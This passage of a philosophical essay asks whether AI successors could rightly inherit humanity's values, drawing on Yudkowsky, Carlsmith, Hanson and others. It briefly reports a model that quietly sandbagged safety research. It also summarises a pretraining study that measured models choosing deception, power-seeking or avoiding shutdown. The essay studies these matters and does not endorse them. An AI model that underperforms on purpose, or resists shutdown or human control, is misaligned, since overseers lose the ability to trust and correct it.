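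This reply distinguishes upbringing from indoctrination by whether the child can later question what it was taught, so it does not automatically favour humans over machines. An AI doesn't choose its training, but a child doesn't choose its upbringing either. If training left an AI able to question what it had learned, it would be in much the same position as a child in this respect. A successor trained never to question its values would not be in that position, even if all of those values came from us.

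Some imposed changes turn out well. After 1945 the Allied powers occupied Germany, banned the Nazi party and authorized a democratic constitution in the western zones. Few Germans today regret this. Defenders of the constitutive claim can say that the occupiers imposed institutions, and that Germans came to value democracy by living with it and by arguing for decades about what their parents had done. On this account, the imposition made the improvement possible but was only part of it.

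That answer does not cover a pill that removes a torturer's cruelty overnight. Most people would say that his values had improved, whether or not he took any part in the change. A defender could reply that better values have replaced his, and that replacing them was right. This is consistent with the constitutive claim, which does not imply that replacement is always wrong. But a successionist could then argue that if replacing a torturer's values is right, replacing humanity's might be right too. The cases still differ, because other people can judge what happened to the torturer and stop the treatment if it goes wrong. After a handoff to outsiders, people might still judge the result but could not change it. This difference supports keeping the power to reverse a change of values, which is a weaker conclusion than the constitutive claim.

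A successionist can also take the milder view that our own reflection is only good evidence that a change of values is an improvement, and that a better source of evidence could replace it. Svavarsdóttir considers an oracle that gives the correct answer to any question of value. If people ask such questions only to get the right answer, the oracle saves them trouble. If they ask partly for the sake of the thinking and feeling involved, the oracle is unwelcome, like someone who names the murderer when we have just started a thriller. Svavarsdóttir recommends that those who hold a dispositional theory of value like Lewis's adopt the second view of why people ask.

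The thriller supports the constitutive claim for some values more than others. If the oracle tells Ines that Schubert is worth loving, she will have learned a fact but will still be bored at the concert. Being told cannot replace listening, because she wanted to hear the music differently. On slavery, by contrast, the enslaved would have wanted the oracle to speak at once and everyone to obey, rather than wait for their owners to work out the answer for themselves, just as the victim's family in a real murder case would want the killer's name.

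Defenders can reply that obeying an oracle would end the slavery without improving the slave owners' values, which would improve only when the owners came to see why slavery was wrong. This seems true, and it lets defenders keep the constitutive claim as a claim about values. But when some people's values do terrible harm to others, stopping the harm matters far more than how the values change. If an outsider could reliably stop such harms and people could not, the constitutive claim would be a poor reason to refuse its help, though a better reason not to let it decide what everyone should love.

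The last objection is that an outsider might become an insider. Immigrants may arrive with values formed entirely elsewhere, but after some years of working, voting and arguing with neighbours, they and their new country have changed each other. Children join in a similar way, though they start with fewer values. Perhaps an AI could too. On the attitude reading, it would belong as soon as it shared our dispositions. On the activity and revision readings, it would have to take part, by raising objections that people can follow and sometimes yielding to theirs.

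Defenders of the continuity argument should accept this, since the third premise applies only to successors that stand outside the valuing process. But they can insist that newcomers join that process before gaining power over it. Children gain power slowly, over years in which adults find out what they are like, and an immigrant usually arrives as one person among millions. Someone who crosses the border with an army is not an immigrant, even if they bring a better legal code, and an AI that received control before it began listening would be in the same position. The number of newcomers also matters. If so many AIs arrived that within a year they were doing nearly all the arguing, the people who were there before could lose their say even if each AI were a sincere participant. There are human precedents, usually called colonization, in which newcomers soon outnumbered and overpowered the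 existing inhabitants.

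## How much a good future must inherit, and whether AIs already inherit it

Even immigrants with unfamiliar values have a great deal in common with their new neighbours. They dislike pain, get bored when nothing changes and want their friends to be real. An AI that had learned nothing from people might share none of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Morals here are what people care about, and metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and change what they care about.

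Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings who trade goods he can't imagine and whose lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if someone who wants it has the power to create it.

### Why losing one value could ruin the rest

The essay gives the argument only in outline, because Yudkowsky had defended most of it elsewhere. It runs roughly as follows.

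1. A good future needs many different things, and the loss of any one of several of them would leave almost nothing of worth.
2. Most possible minds would not care about all of these things, and neither intelligence nor competition would make them care.
3. Powerful minds bring about what they value, and produce other good things only by accident.
4. Once nobody holds a value, nobody will try to restore it.
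5. So if minds without a detailed inheritance from us control the future, it will almost certainly contain almost nothing of worth.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want all the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it might feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. A third might value discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with machines that make discoveries but enjoy nothing. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He claims that more than one of our values is essential to a good future, but not that all of them are.

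Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as stupid, because boredom is a particular mechanism that evolution happened to give us. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has a reason to explore, since it may find a better option, but that reason runs out. With a billion moments to fill, it might spend ten million sampling experiences and the other 990 million repeating the best one, which would be a success by its own standard. It would not notice that its goals were wrong and rewrite them, because it would use those same goals to judge the rewriting. For example, a machine that wanted only paperclips would choose even its future values by which ones led to the most paperclips.

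Yudkowsky says that when people abandon old values for better ones, they always do so by some higher standard, and that this standard exists only in human brains. Inheritance matters to him because an outsider is very unlikely to share our values without it. This is a prediction, whereas the constitutive claim would apply even to an outsider whose values were excellent. If an outsider happened by pure luck to care about everything we care about, Yudkowsky could agree that it would make a wonderful future. He can therefore accept the transfer argument's premise that the origin of values does not affect their worth, while denying that AIs without our values would realize more value than we would.

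"Almost nothing" is probably too strong for some outsiders. Suppose that humans die out and octopuses evolve into a species that plays, mourns and makes art. They would have learned nothing from us, but many people would give something up to have that world instead of a dead one. Natural selection may well repeatedly produce creatures that feel pleasure and pain, so their values would not be random. An AI might feel neither, and its goals would depend on how its training went. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect AI outsiders to be more like the paperclip machine than the octopuses.

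Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that AIs are in charge. They imagine a world of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war, very little suffering and a restored Earth, and ask how it could still fall far short of what was possible. Its people might make a moral mistake without noticing it. They could treat conscious digital beings as property, fill the world with bliss when knowledge and friendship also mattered, or spend their resources on rich, striving lives when only the quality of experience mattered.

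Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth, its average score is 0.73, but its value is only about 0.03. The average value of all futures with five factors is also about 0.03. A future better than 75 percent of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent has a value of 0.48.

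*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which do not seem hard to produce. It also notes that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth almost nothing, so the result depends heavily on how many factors one counts. The model also describes a world where nobody seriously tries to reach the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such an outcome to a small island, which a crew can still reach if it navigates well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting people to agree on what the best outcome is, even in reasonably good conditions. Humans could make most of these errors with their values intact, so inheriting human values may be necessary for a near-best future, but it is not enough.

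How exactly a successor must inherit our values depends on the kind of error it makes, because leaving out a value can do far more damage than misjudging its weight. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure and novelty, and the value of its future is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives the maximum, 50 × 50, or 2,500. A successor that doesn't care about novelty puts everything into pleasure and gets 100 × 0, or 0. A successor that cares about both but overrates pleasure might split the effort 60 to 40 and get 2,400, which is 96 percent of the maximum.

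Katja Grace, an AI researcher quoted in Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, doubts that trained AIs will leave values out. One could call human faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never omit the nose. A system that learned values from millions of human examples might likewise get every part roughly right.

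The usual reply is that a powerful successor would be looking for the best possible future, whereas the face programs only have to produce typical faces. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, as when teachers who aim at test scores stop teaching the subject. *Extremal Goodhart* is the version of the law for very powerful searches. Two standards may agree about every situation anyone has met, but when a search covers vastly more options, the option that scores highest on one standard may be bizarre and do no better on the other than a random choice. For example, when researchers search for the picture that an image-recognition program rates most highly as a peacock, they sometimes get a pattern that looks like nothing at all. Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen. He doesn't think it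 is airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the two standards disagree.

### Inheriting the means of revision

If a successor had to inherit our present morals exactly, it would lock in our mistakes. Yudkowsky wants it to inherit our metamorals as well, so that the future can improve. His colleague Nate Soares relies almost entirely on metamorals. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares considers a small group that has the power to steer the arrival of advanced AI. He thinks it should stop the world from being destroyed, decide as little else as possible, and then return the question of what the future will be like to "some healthy process" of moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. We are glad they couldn't, and people in the future should be able to be glad that we didn't lock in ours.

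Soares thinks this is enough because a good process will find errors in whatever morals people start with, including errors that nobody suspects today, so nobody has to write down what is good beforehand. Once there is no immediate danger of someone destroying the world, people can take as much time as they need. He guesses that if an AI worked out what he personally would want after ideal reflection, it would reach almost the same answer as for humanity as a whole, because he cares about fairness and about people's ability to choose their own future.

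A commenter on Soares's essay replied, much as Torges does about ideal reflection, that no procedure is neutral, so whoever picks one influences the result. Another reader answered that reflection should lead people to agree on whether slavery is wrong, even if they never agree about ice cream, and that people with different tastes can live differently. But the dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists resembles neither example. It affects what would fill whole galaxies, so it is not a matter of taste, and nobody has shown that reflection would settle it.

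It is also doubtful that anyone could inherit metamorals without morals. Arguments turned many people against slavery, but those arguments worked because the people already cared about pain and knew what it was to be humiliated. A mind that argued as we do but shared none of our concerns could reason flawlessly from its own premises and never arrive at anything we valued. Soares can do without a list of values because the people who take part in his process would bring their own, but outsiders who ran the same process would bring different ones.

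Metamorals, the methods people use to settle moral questions, change too. Many people once consulted an oracle or the wishes of their ancestors, and fewer do so now. A successor that kept the methods of 2026 might therefore lock in a flawed way of correcting moral mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes a trade-off between fixed values, which may lock in a wrong morality, and freely evolving values, which may drift away from anything we would recognize as moral. The essay recommends preserving a few fundamental principles, protected by self-correcting mechanisms, while everything else changes. Someone today would still have to choose those principles, and could choose badly.

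### Whether other people are a threat too

The fragility argument has the awkward consequence that it may give us reason to distrust other humans as well as AIs. The economist Robin Hanson asks why we should trust our distant human descendants more than AIs, and Carlsmith extends this challenge to the people around us. Yudkowsky tends to expect a single agent to become powerful enough to arrange the whole reachable universe as it likes. Carlsmith asks what would happen if that agent were another human.

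Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. Yudkowsky says that each of these futures omits something without which all value would be lost. Unless reflection changed the friends' minds, they would be no better as absolute rulers than the paperclip machine. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who want only to minimize suffering read the same blogs and agree about most practical questions. But with unlimited power, the happiness maximizers would fill the universe with bliss, while the others might prefer to leave it empty.

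Carlsmith borrows an image from Scott Alexander to illustrate how moral theories agree about most of ordinary life, where people learned their morals, but diverge when someone takes them to extremes. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger making that trip can take any of them. After West Oakland, the lines go to opposite ends of the region.

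By the same reasoning, you would also have to distrust your future self, because a book, a love affair or indigestion might change your values slightly. You could then trust nobody with the universe except your present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He presents it as a reason to doubt or qualify the assumptions that lead to it.

One reply is that humans would converge if they reflected long enough, since they have similar brains, bodies and upbringings. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Similarity might still be enough if people mostly disagree about how much different things matter. In the example of pleasure and novelty, someone who favoured an even split would lose only 4 percent of the value in a future run by someone who favoured 60 to 40. This reasoning doesn't apply to the friends who would accept an experience machine, because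 they don't care at all about something that others consider essential. Even so, Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

He puts more weight on the balance of power. People already live beside neighbours they would never want as absolute rulers, and laws, elections and rival powers stop those neighbours from gaining that much power. If this is right, how much a successor must inherit depends on how much power it has. An AI with very odd values might do little harm if it had one vote among billions, but not if it controlled everything. Dividing power among AIs would not be enough. A world split between machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks would have no dictator, but nothing good would happen in it. So those who care about good things need enough power to protect them.

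A reader of Carlsmith's essay made another argument against fragility. If adding powerful beings who do not share our values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The reader doubted that a person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power in the smaller population. The reader made an exception for AIs that were warlike, stood outside our culture or formed a natural coalition against humans. That exception could cover many of the AIs that Yudkowsky fears.

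Defenders of the fragility thesis therefore have to decide how small a difference in values can ruin the future. If a tiny difference is enough, a human dictator is hardly safer than an AI. It seems more plausible that only large omissions would ruin it, in which case humans are mostly safe from one another, and people would also be mostly safe under an AI that learned our values a little imperfectly. Yudkowsky's argument would then still count heavily against giving control to successors whose values are not inherited from ours, but it would give much less reason to reject a successor that inherited our values incompletely.

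### Whether shaping later values is tyranny

Even a generation that passed on good values might be taking too much power over later ones. The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis raised this worry in *The Abolition of Man* in 1943, and Carlsmith discusses it in another essay of the same series. Lewis imagined a generation that understood human psychology well enough to give everyone born afterwards whatever values it liked. He called the few people who would use this power "the conditioners". Later people might own wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those machines would be used.

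C. S. Lewis compared good teachers to old birds that teach young birds to fly, and conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who sincerely tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country is passing on a belief that he thinks binds him too. If he says it only because brave soldiers are useful, he is conditioning the boy. This distinction depended on Lewis's moral realism. He believed that teacher and pupil both answer to a moral law that neither of them made, which he called the *Tao*. Without such a law, he thought, people who shape others' values are merely imposing their own preferences, which is tyranny. This charge would apply to Soares's plan too, because setting up a process of reflection also gives present people's preferences power over the future.

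Carlsmith answers that an unpleasant consequence of denying the moral law is no evidence that the law exists. He also thinks C. S. Lewis uses the word "tyranny" too broadly, because if there is no moral law, the word would apply to every parent who teaches a child to share. Parents couldn't avoid the charge by deferring to the child's existing values, because a small child has few settled ones.

Carlsmith distinguishes between choosing who will exist and altering someone who already does. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would love only paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and be glad to exist. Creating Bob changes nobody's mind. But if Alice already exists and you break into her house and rewire her brain until it resembles Bob's, you do her a terrible wrong, even though the resulting values are the same. On the compatibilist view, Bob is also as free as anyone else, because he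 thinks things over and acts on his own reasons, whether another person or nature caused him to have them.

This doesn't excuse every way of shaping the future. Carlsmith considers a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, deeply loyal to his regime. The dictator has brainwashed nobody, and the copies are glad to exist, but Carlsmith still calls this tyranny. Lock-in may explain why, since people made to be loyal forever could never turn against the regime. If so, one generation could shape the next a great deal without tyranny, as long as the next can revise the values it receives. Refusing to shape later values at all isn't obviously better, because chance, natural selection and less scrupulous people would shape them instead.

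AI training is harder to defend than the creation of Bob, because developers repeatedly adjust a partly formed mind instead of producing a finished one in one step. At some point that mind may acquire values it doesn't want them to change. If such an AI matters morally, further training may resemble the attack on Alice. Carlsmith would allow further training in self-defence, just as he would allow someone to stop a Nazi from shooting children by hitting him with a dart that made him permanently kind. He would be much more reluctant to use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who collected paperclips. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes AIs will be our heirs, because they get their values from us through training.

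### What AIs have learned from human writing

One researcher at the symposium on worthy successors thought the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from our text. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) partly agrees. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it has evolved a sense of taste that warns of poison. Language models have no such need. If the power failed, a model would stop without having tried to prevent it. Heylighen concludes that models have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values".

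Heylighen also holds that models absorb human values from text, because values guided the people who wrote it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add "wrong" or "evil", since that is what people write. On this account, then, AIs would preserve the human spirit roughly as a library does, because they inherit the content of our values but do not care about anything.

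Heylighen's standard for caring may be too strict. People also get many of their views about justice and music from others, and some have died for those views, so a value can move someone without helping them survive. Heylighen could reply that even a sense of fairness grows out of old biological instincts, which no model has. But his claim that models have no goals beyond those their users give them is harder to defend. OpenAI has reported that one of its models quietly did worse work on some safety research, and has linked this to the model's ethical doubts. Whatever caused that conduct, it suggests that acquired preferences can affect what a model does when its users want something else.

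In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model's training text about AI affects its choices. They trained four models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the rest to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

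| What the model read | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The benefit remained after the kind of further training that turns such a model into an assistant. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, so training on text about bad conduct does not simply produce bad conduct.

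These results make human writing look like a more mixed inheritance than Heylighen suggests. People write that murder is wrong, but they also write many stories and warnings about machines that betray their makers. A model that has learned to expect this of AIs may do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI. The good example came largely from machines, because Tice and colleagues had other language models write the invented documents. This still fits the definition of inheritance, since people chose the lesson and the models that wrote the documents had learned from people. But the lesson is further removed from human experience than the researcher at the symposium seemed to have in mind.

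The study also measures something narrower than human values. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The researchers count loyalty to the specification as the good choice. An AI that always chose this way would be obedient but might not care about anything people care about. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and picking the better of two written answers is easier than behaving well through days of work.

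*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each model and placed the models' and people's answers on the same ten scales. The models formed a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the wide human range. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than the two most dissimilar countries are from each other (0.484 on the study's measure of distance). Of the 21 models that the researchers list as representative, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country.

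*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that language models' answers are closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. GPT-3.5, now an old model, matched them best. Its answers agreed, for example, that immigration strengthens cultural diversity. The study notes that much of the match concerns views often associated with human rights, so it is not necessarily a fault. A model's answers could also be closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's and still be far from both.

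If models are to be heirs, the narrowness that Zhang and colleagues found in their values may matter more than the distance from ours. People reconsider their values largely because they live among others who disagree with them. A civilization of AIs from this one cluster might keep some of our conclusions without most of the disagreements that lead us to revise them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to training that aims to make models stable and controllable, so developers could perhaps reduce it.

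Surveys like these mostly ask about ordinary life, where Alexander's comparison suggests that different value systems largely agree. A model might answer every question as a thoughtful Dane would and still want something appalling if it controlled a galaxy. Its answers are therefore better evidence that it has learned human opinions than that it would be safe to let it act on them without limit.

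These studies provide even less evidence about metamorals. Tice and colleagues used documents that explained why the AIs had rejected the alternative, but each scenario had thousands of these documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of repetition. Children learn much of their morality by repetition too, but many of them later question it. A better test would give a model a good argument against one of its views and a bad argument that was equally long and confidently worded. If only the good argument changed the model's behavior in situations the argument hadn't mentioned, that would be some evidence that the model had inherited a way of revising values, although many people would sometimes fail the same test.

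Even a model that passed would have little chance to use this ability. Heylighen points out that a language model's connections stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it concludes in one conversation unless someone records the conclusion and supplies it in later ones. Developers revise an AI's values by retraining or replacing it. Today's models are therefore more like copies that people keep updating than heirs that revise what they have learned.

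## Gradual descent, replacement and loyalty to existing valuers

Suppose future AIs could keep learning after training, and the AIs that succeeded us revised their own values. After a thousand years they would probably hold few of the opinions they had learned from us, but our human descendants might not hold many of them either. Anyone who dreads this change in AIs but accepts it in our descendants must either identify something that descent has and replacement lacks, or admit to being loyal to human beings regardless of what they value.

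### Chimps and llamas

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects succession but would accept enormous changes in what humans are. She has no objection to the long process by which, as she puts it, chimps became humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). But she would object to a history in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilized the chimps and took over the planet. In a change she would accept, each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, and no group replaces another at any particular moment.

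Her rule doesn't require change to take a long time. She might accept descendants produced by a very fast computer simulation of her family's evolution, provided everyone along the way had lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less sure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but she leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on and approve each step.

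The llamas differ from human descendants in two ways. They were not born to the chimps, and they sterilized them. Sterilizing the chimps would wrong them whatever came afterwards, even if their own children did it. To consider descent separately, suppose instead that the chimps chose to have fewer young and had spent centuries teaching the llamas everything they knew. The llamas would then have learned their values from the chimps, and the chimps could have approved each step. Whether this satisfies Panickssery's rule depends on whether coming from the last generation requires birth or can include upbringing. Her attachment to family suggests that it requires birth. Upbringing is enough for the continuity argument, because that argument is about values.

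Endorsement also fits evolution badly. Our apelike ancestors raised their young without endorsing anything. Human parents do welcome their children, but mostly before they know what the children will believe. The rule makes more sense as a demand on creatures who can reflect than as an account of how we evolved.

### Fifty approved steps

Most of a society's values can disappear even if every generation approves of the next. Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of the previous one's values, never recovers a lost value, and approves of its children. After *n* generations, the share of the original values that remains is 0.95 to the power *n*. About half remain after fourteen generations, and 7.7 percent remain after fifty, or about 1,500 years at thirty years each. An outsider that happened to share a tenth of our values would then be slightly closer to us than our descendants would be.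 Stronger attachment to tradition only delays this loss. If each generation kept 99 percent, 60 percent would remain after fifty generations, but the share would still fall to 7.7 percent after 255.

Approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the whole change, because each generation judges by standards that the previous step altered. A series of approved steps can even lead back to the original values. Strict parents may raise children who prize freedom, who raise children who prize belonging, who raise children as strict as their great-grandparents. These three changes can't all be improvements by one fixed standard, because the last generation would then have better values than the first, and it has the same ones. This is compatible with the continuity argument's second premise, which says that a change must come from people's own valuing to be an improvement, but not that every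 such change is one. But people who reject replacement because of its end result also have to consider the end result of gradual change.

The figure of 7.7 percent also depends on how one counts values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Robin Hanson told Katja Grace that someone might let a song disappear as long as hip hop survived, let hip hop go as long as people had music, and let music go as long as people enjoyed something just as difficult and expressive. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. A generation that may keep very little when we count songs keeps nearly everything if we count the love of music instead.

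Grace thought that core values such as enjoyment had changed much less than the means of pursuing them, while Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. A stable core would limit how much of our values could be lost, however many generations passed. If 40 percent of our values never changed and the rest eroded along the chain of generations, about 45 percent would remain after fifty generations.

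We can roughly check this against history. About 134 generations separate us from the China of 2000 BC, so if each generation kept 95 percent of the previous one's values, as in the original chain, we would share a tenth of one percent of that society's values. Yet in another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilization that spread those ancient values across the galaxy. He may underrate how strange they would seem to him. If he is right, though, either each generation keeps far more than 95 percent of what matters most, or a future can be good by our standards while sharing few of our particular values.

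A continuous path has advantages that we miss if we measure only how far values have moved. People at each step can object while they still have the power to turn back. They can also explain their values to the generation before, so in principle the fiftieth generation could retrace the whole argument for a visitor from the first, as the grandson could for his devout grandmother. If values had changed only because a plague killed everyone who held the old ones, there would be parents and children at every step but no argument to retrace. Biological descent alone is therefore not enough to support the continuity argument.

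### Hanson on our strange descendants

Hanson doubts that argument explains much of how human values have changed. His case in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* runs roughly as follows.

1. Human values have changed enormously, and reasoning has had only a modest influence on the changes.
2. Such change will continue and probably accelerate, so even without AI our descendants would come to differ greatly from us and would take over our positions of power.
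3. AIs built to fill human roles will start with many of our values and then drift, as human values do.
4. So we have no good reason to worry more about AI descendants than about human ones.

Hanson attributes the extra worry to partiality, which he thinks is stronger between humans and AIs than across almost any other divide. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he compares it to the fear that might lead someone to ban leaving Earth, that settlers in space would one day outnumber the people on Earth and perhaps kill them. But before there are any settlers, Hanson says, there is no rival group to oppose, only different kinds of possible descendant. He considers AIs literally our descendants, because culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, and AIs are inheriting our culture.

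Hanson allows one exception, that hostility to settlers might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. By the same reasoning, nearly every parent might have grounds for hostility to AIs, because nearly everyone's biological descendants will be less suited than AIs to life as software. Hanson would reply that the AIs are those parents' descendants too.

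That reply relies on a very broad use of "descendant", which Hanson applies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* to any future thing that resembles an earlier thing and exists because of it. Novels inspired by your novel are your descendants, and so, technically, are pebbles set rolling by a pebble you kicked. Readers objected that people care about particular children, or about traits they share with other humans, and not about descendants as such. This seems right, since calling the pebbles descendants gives nobody a reason to look after them. Hanson also argues that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, however strange. But people use contraception without concluding that they have made a mistake, so what natural selection favours does not settle what anyone should want. One of his criteria for a descendant worth supporting is also that it does little harm to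 other descendants, and AIs that displaced our children would do badly on it.

Hanson's argument about drift is harder to answer. One reply is that it matters how values change. Hanson expects AI values to drift along with human values while AIs are a small part of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it. Defenders of continuity can accept the first stage and object to the second. But as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, earlier humans did not endorse the drift of human values either. If Hanson is right about its causes, much of human history is open to the same objection. So this reply favours human descendants only to the extent that people change their values by thinking and arguing. The campaign against slavery suggests that they sometimes do, though wars and economic change also contributed.

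The other reply is that value drift is bad whether humans or AIs cause it. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that future humans would make a world we would find worthless even after full reflection. If so, he says, people who care about the future have more reason to steer it, and no reason to relax about AIs. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't controlled theirs. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more like them. Aristotle might be, for example, if we could convince him that slavery is wrong.

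In Lantz's account, Hanson appealed to fairness, telling Grace that our ancestors took the same risk with us and that descendants should be free to choose what they become. But he also holds that reasoning plays little part in how values change. If competition and circumstance mostly determine values, our descendants won't be choosing theirs anyway, and guiding the change would take less freedom from them than he suggests. He also warns, more practically, that a civilization united enough to prevent strange changes might never leave its solar system and would slowly decay. That danger is real, but it counts more against stopping change than against guiding it.

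### Whether speed matters

Many people say that AIs differ from human descendants because they would change much faster. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that culture should change fairly fast too, and that he isn't sure why clock time matters compared with how much the important creatures experience. Panickssery's simulated family seems to support him, since its members would experience everything their slower counterparts would.

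But everyone in that family lives at the same speed. Suppose AIs passed through a generation every week. The people alive at the start would still be alive fifty generations later, but they would have had less than a year to follow fifty generations of argument. In Lantz's account, Hanson assured Mowshowitz that change wouldn't happen faster than we can adapt. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said whoever dominated the economy. If AIs dominate it, change could meet this standard and still be too fast for any human to adapt to.

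Clock time therefore matters because humans need time to understand a change, object to it and perhaps be persuaded. This is a reason to slow down, but it sets no limit on how far values may eventually move and gives no reason to prefer human descendants to AIs that changed at the same pace.

### Whether the successors would be us

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological, and that some of it comes in degrees. He distinguished *connectedness*, or direct links such as memories and intentions, from *continuity*, or overlapping chains of strong connections. A woman of seventy may have few direct links with the girl she was at six, but a chain of days, each strongly connected with the next, joins the two. Similarly, if each of fifty generations keeps 95 percent of the last one's values, an unbroken chain joins the first generation to the last,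 even though the two have little in common.

Parfit thought that both relations matter, and that people may reasonably care less about a future self with whom they have weaker connections. By analogy, we could care about the fiftieth generation but less than about the second, whether it was human or artificial. He also thought that it doesn't matter what causes the links. If so, it wouldn't matter whether our successors got our values through training or through childhood, provided as much was passed on. In another of his cases, surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies, and each resulting person has what matters in survival. A civilization could likewise divide into human and artificial heirs, so accepting AIs as heirs wouldn't require disinheriting humans.

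The analogy is limited because the woman of seventy is still alive, whereas earlier generations are dead. A mother does not survive in her daughter, even if the daughter shares all her values. Parfit's view helps explain what a civilization might preserve through change, but the civilization's members still die.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks whether the word "us" could include AIs, which affects what counts as our extinction. The answer depends on what we are. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self, which would go with its brain if surgeons transplanted it into another body.

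Ordinary animalism has trouble even with human descendants. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage turns our descendants into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys our art. Few people would call this our extinction, so an animalist might widen "us" to include organisms properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The wider definition still excludes AIs that are not organisms. It also seems to imply that we would die out if people survived a disaster by gradually replacing everything below their brains with machinery, and many people would reject that conclusion.

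On the psychological approach, AIs with the right kind of consciousness and mental life could be some of us, if having a mind depends only on how a system works and not on what it is made of. In that case, we could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli does not welcome this prospect, and he doubts that a digital system could have the required kind of consciousness.

Even if an outsider could be one of us in Sauchelli's sense, it might not share any of our values. Belonging to the same kind as someone is different from continuing anything of theirs. If everyone in a village died and strangers settled there, the strangers would be people just as the villagers were, but they wouldn't carry on the villagers' lives or customs. Someone who wants humanity to survive may be hoping that minds of our kind go on existing, that our ways of caring about things continue, or that particular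 people live. Sauchelli's question is about the first of these.

### Cherishing what already exists

Panickssery's own objection to succession is based on her attachment to particular people. She prefers her family to random people with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't claim that this preference follows from a moral truth, or that you should prefer her family to yours. She expects most people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and that our species should continue to exist.

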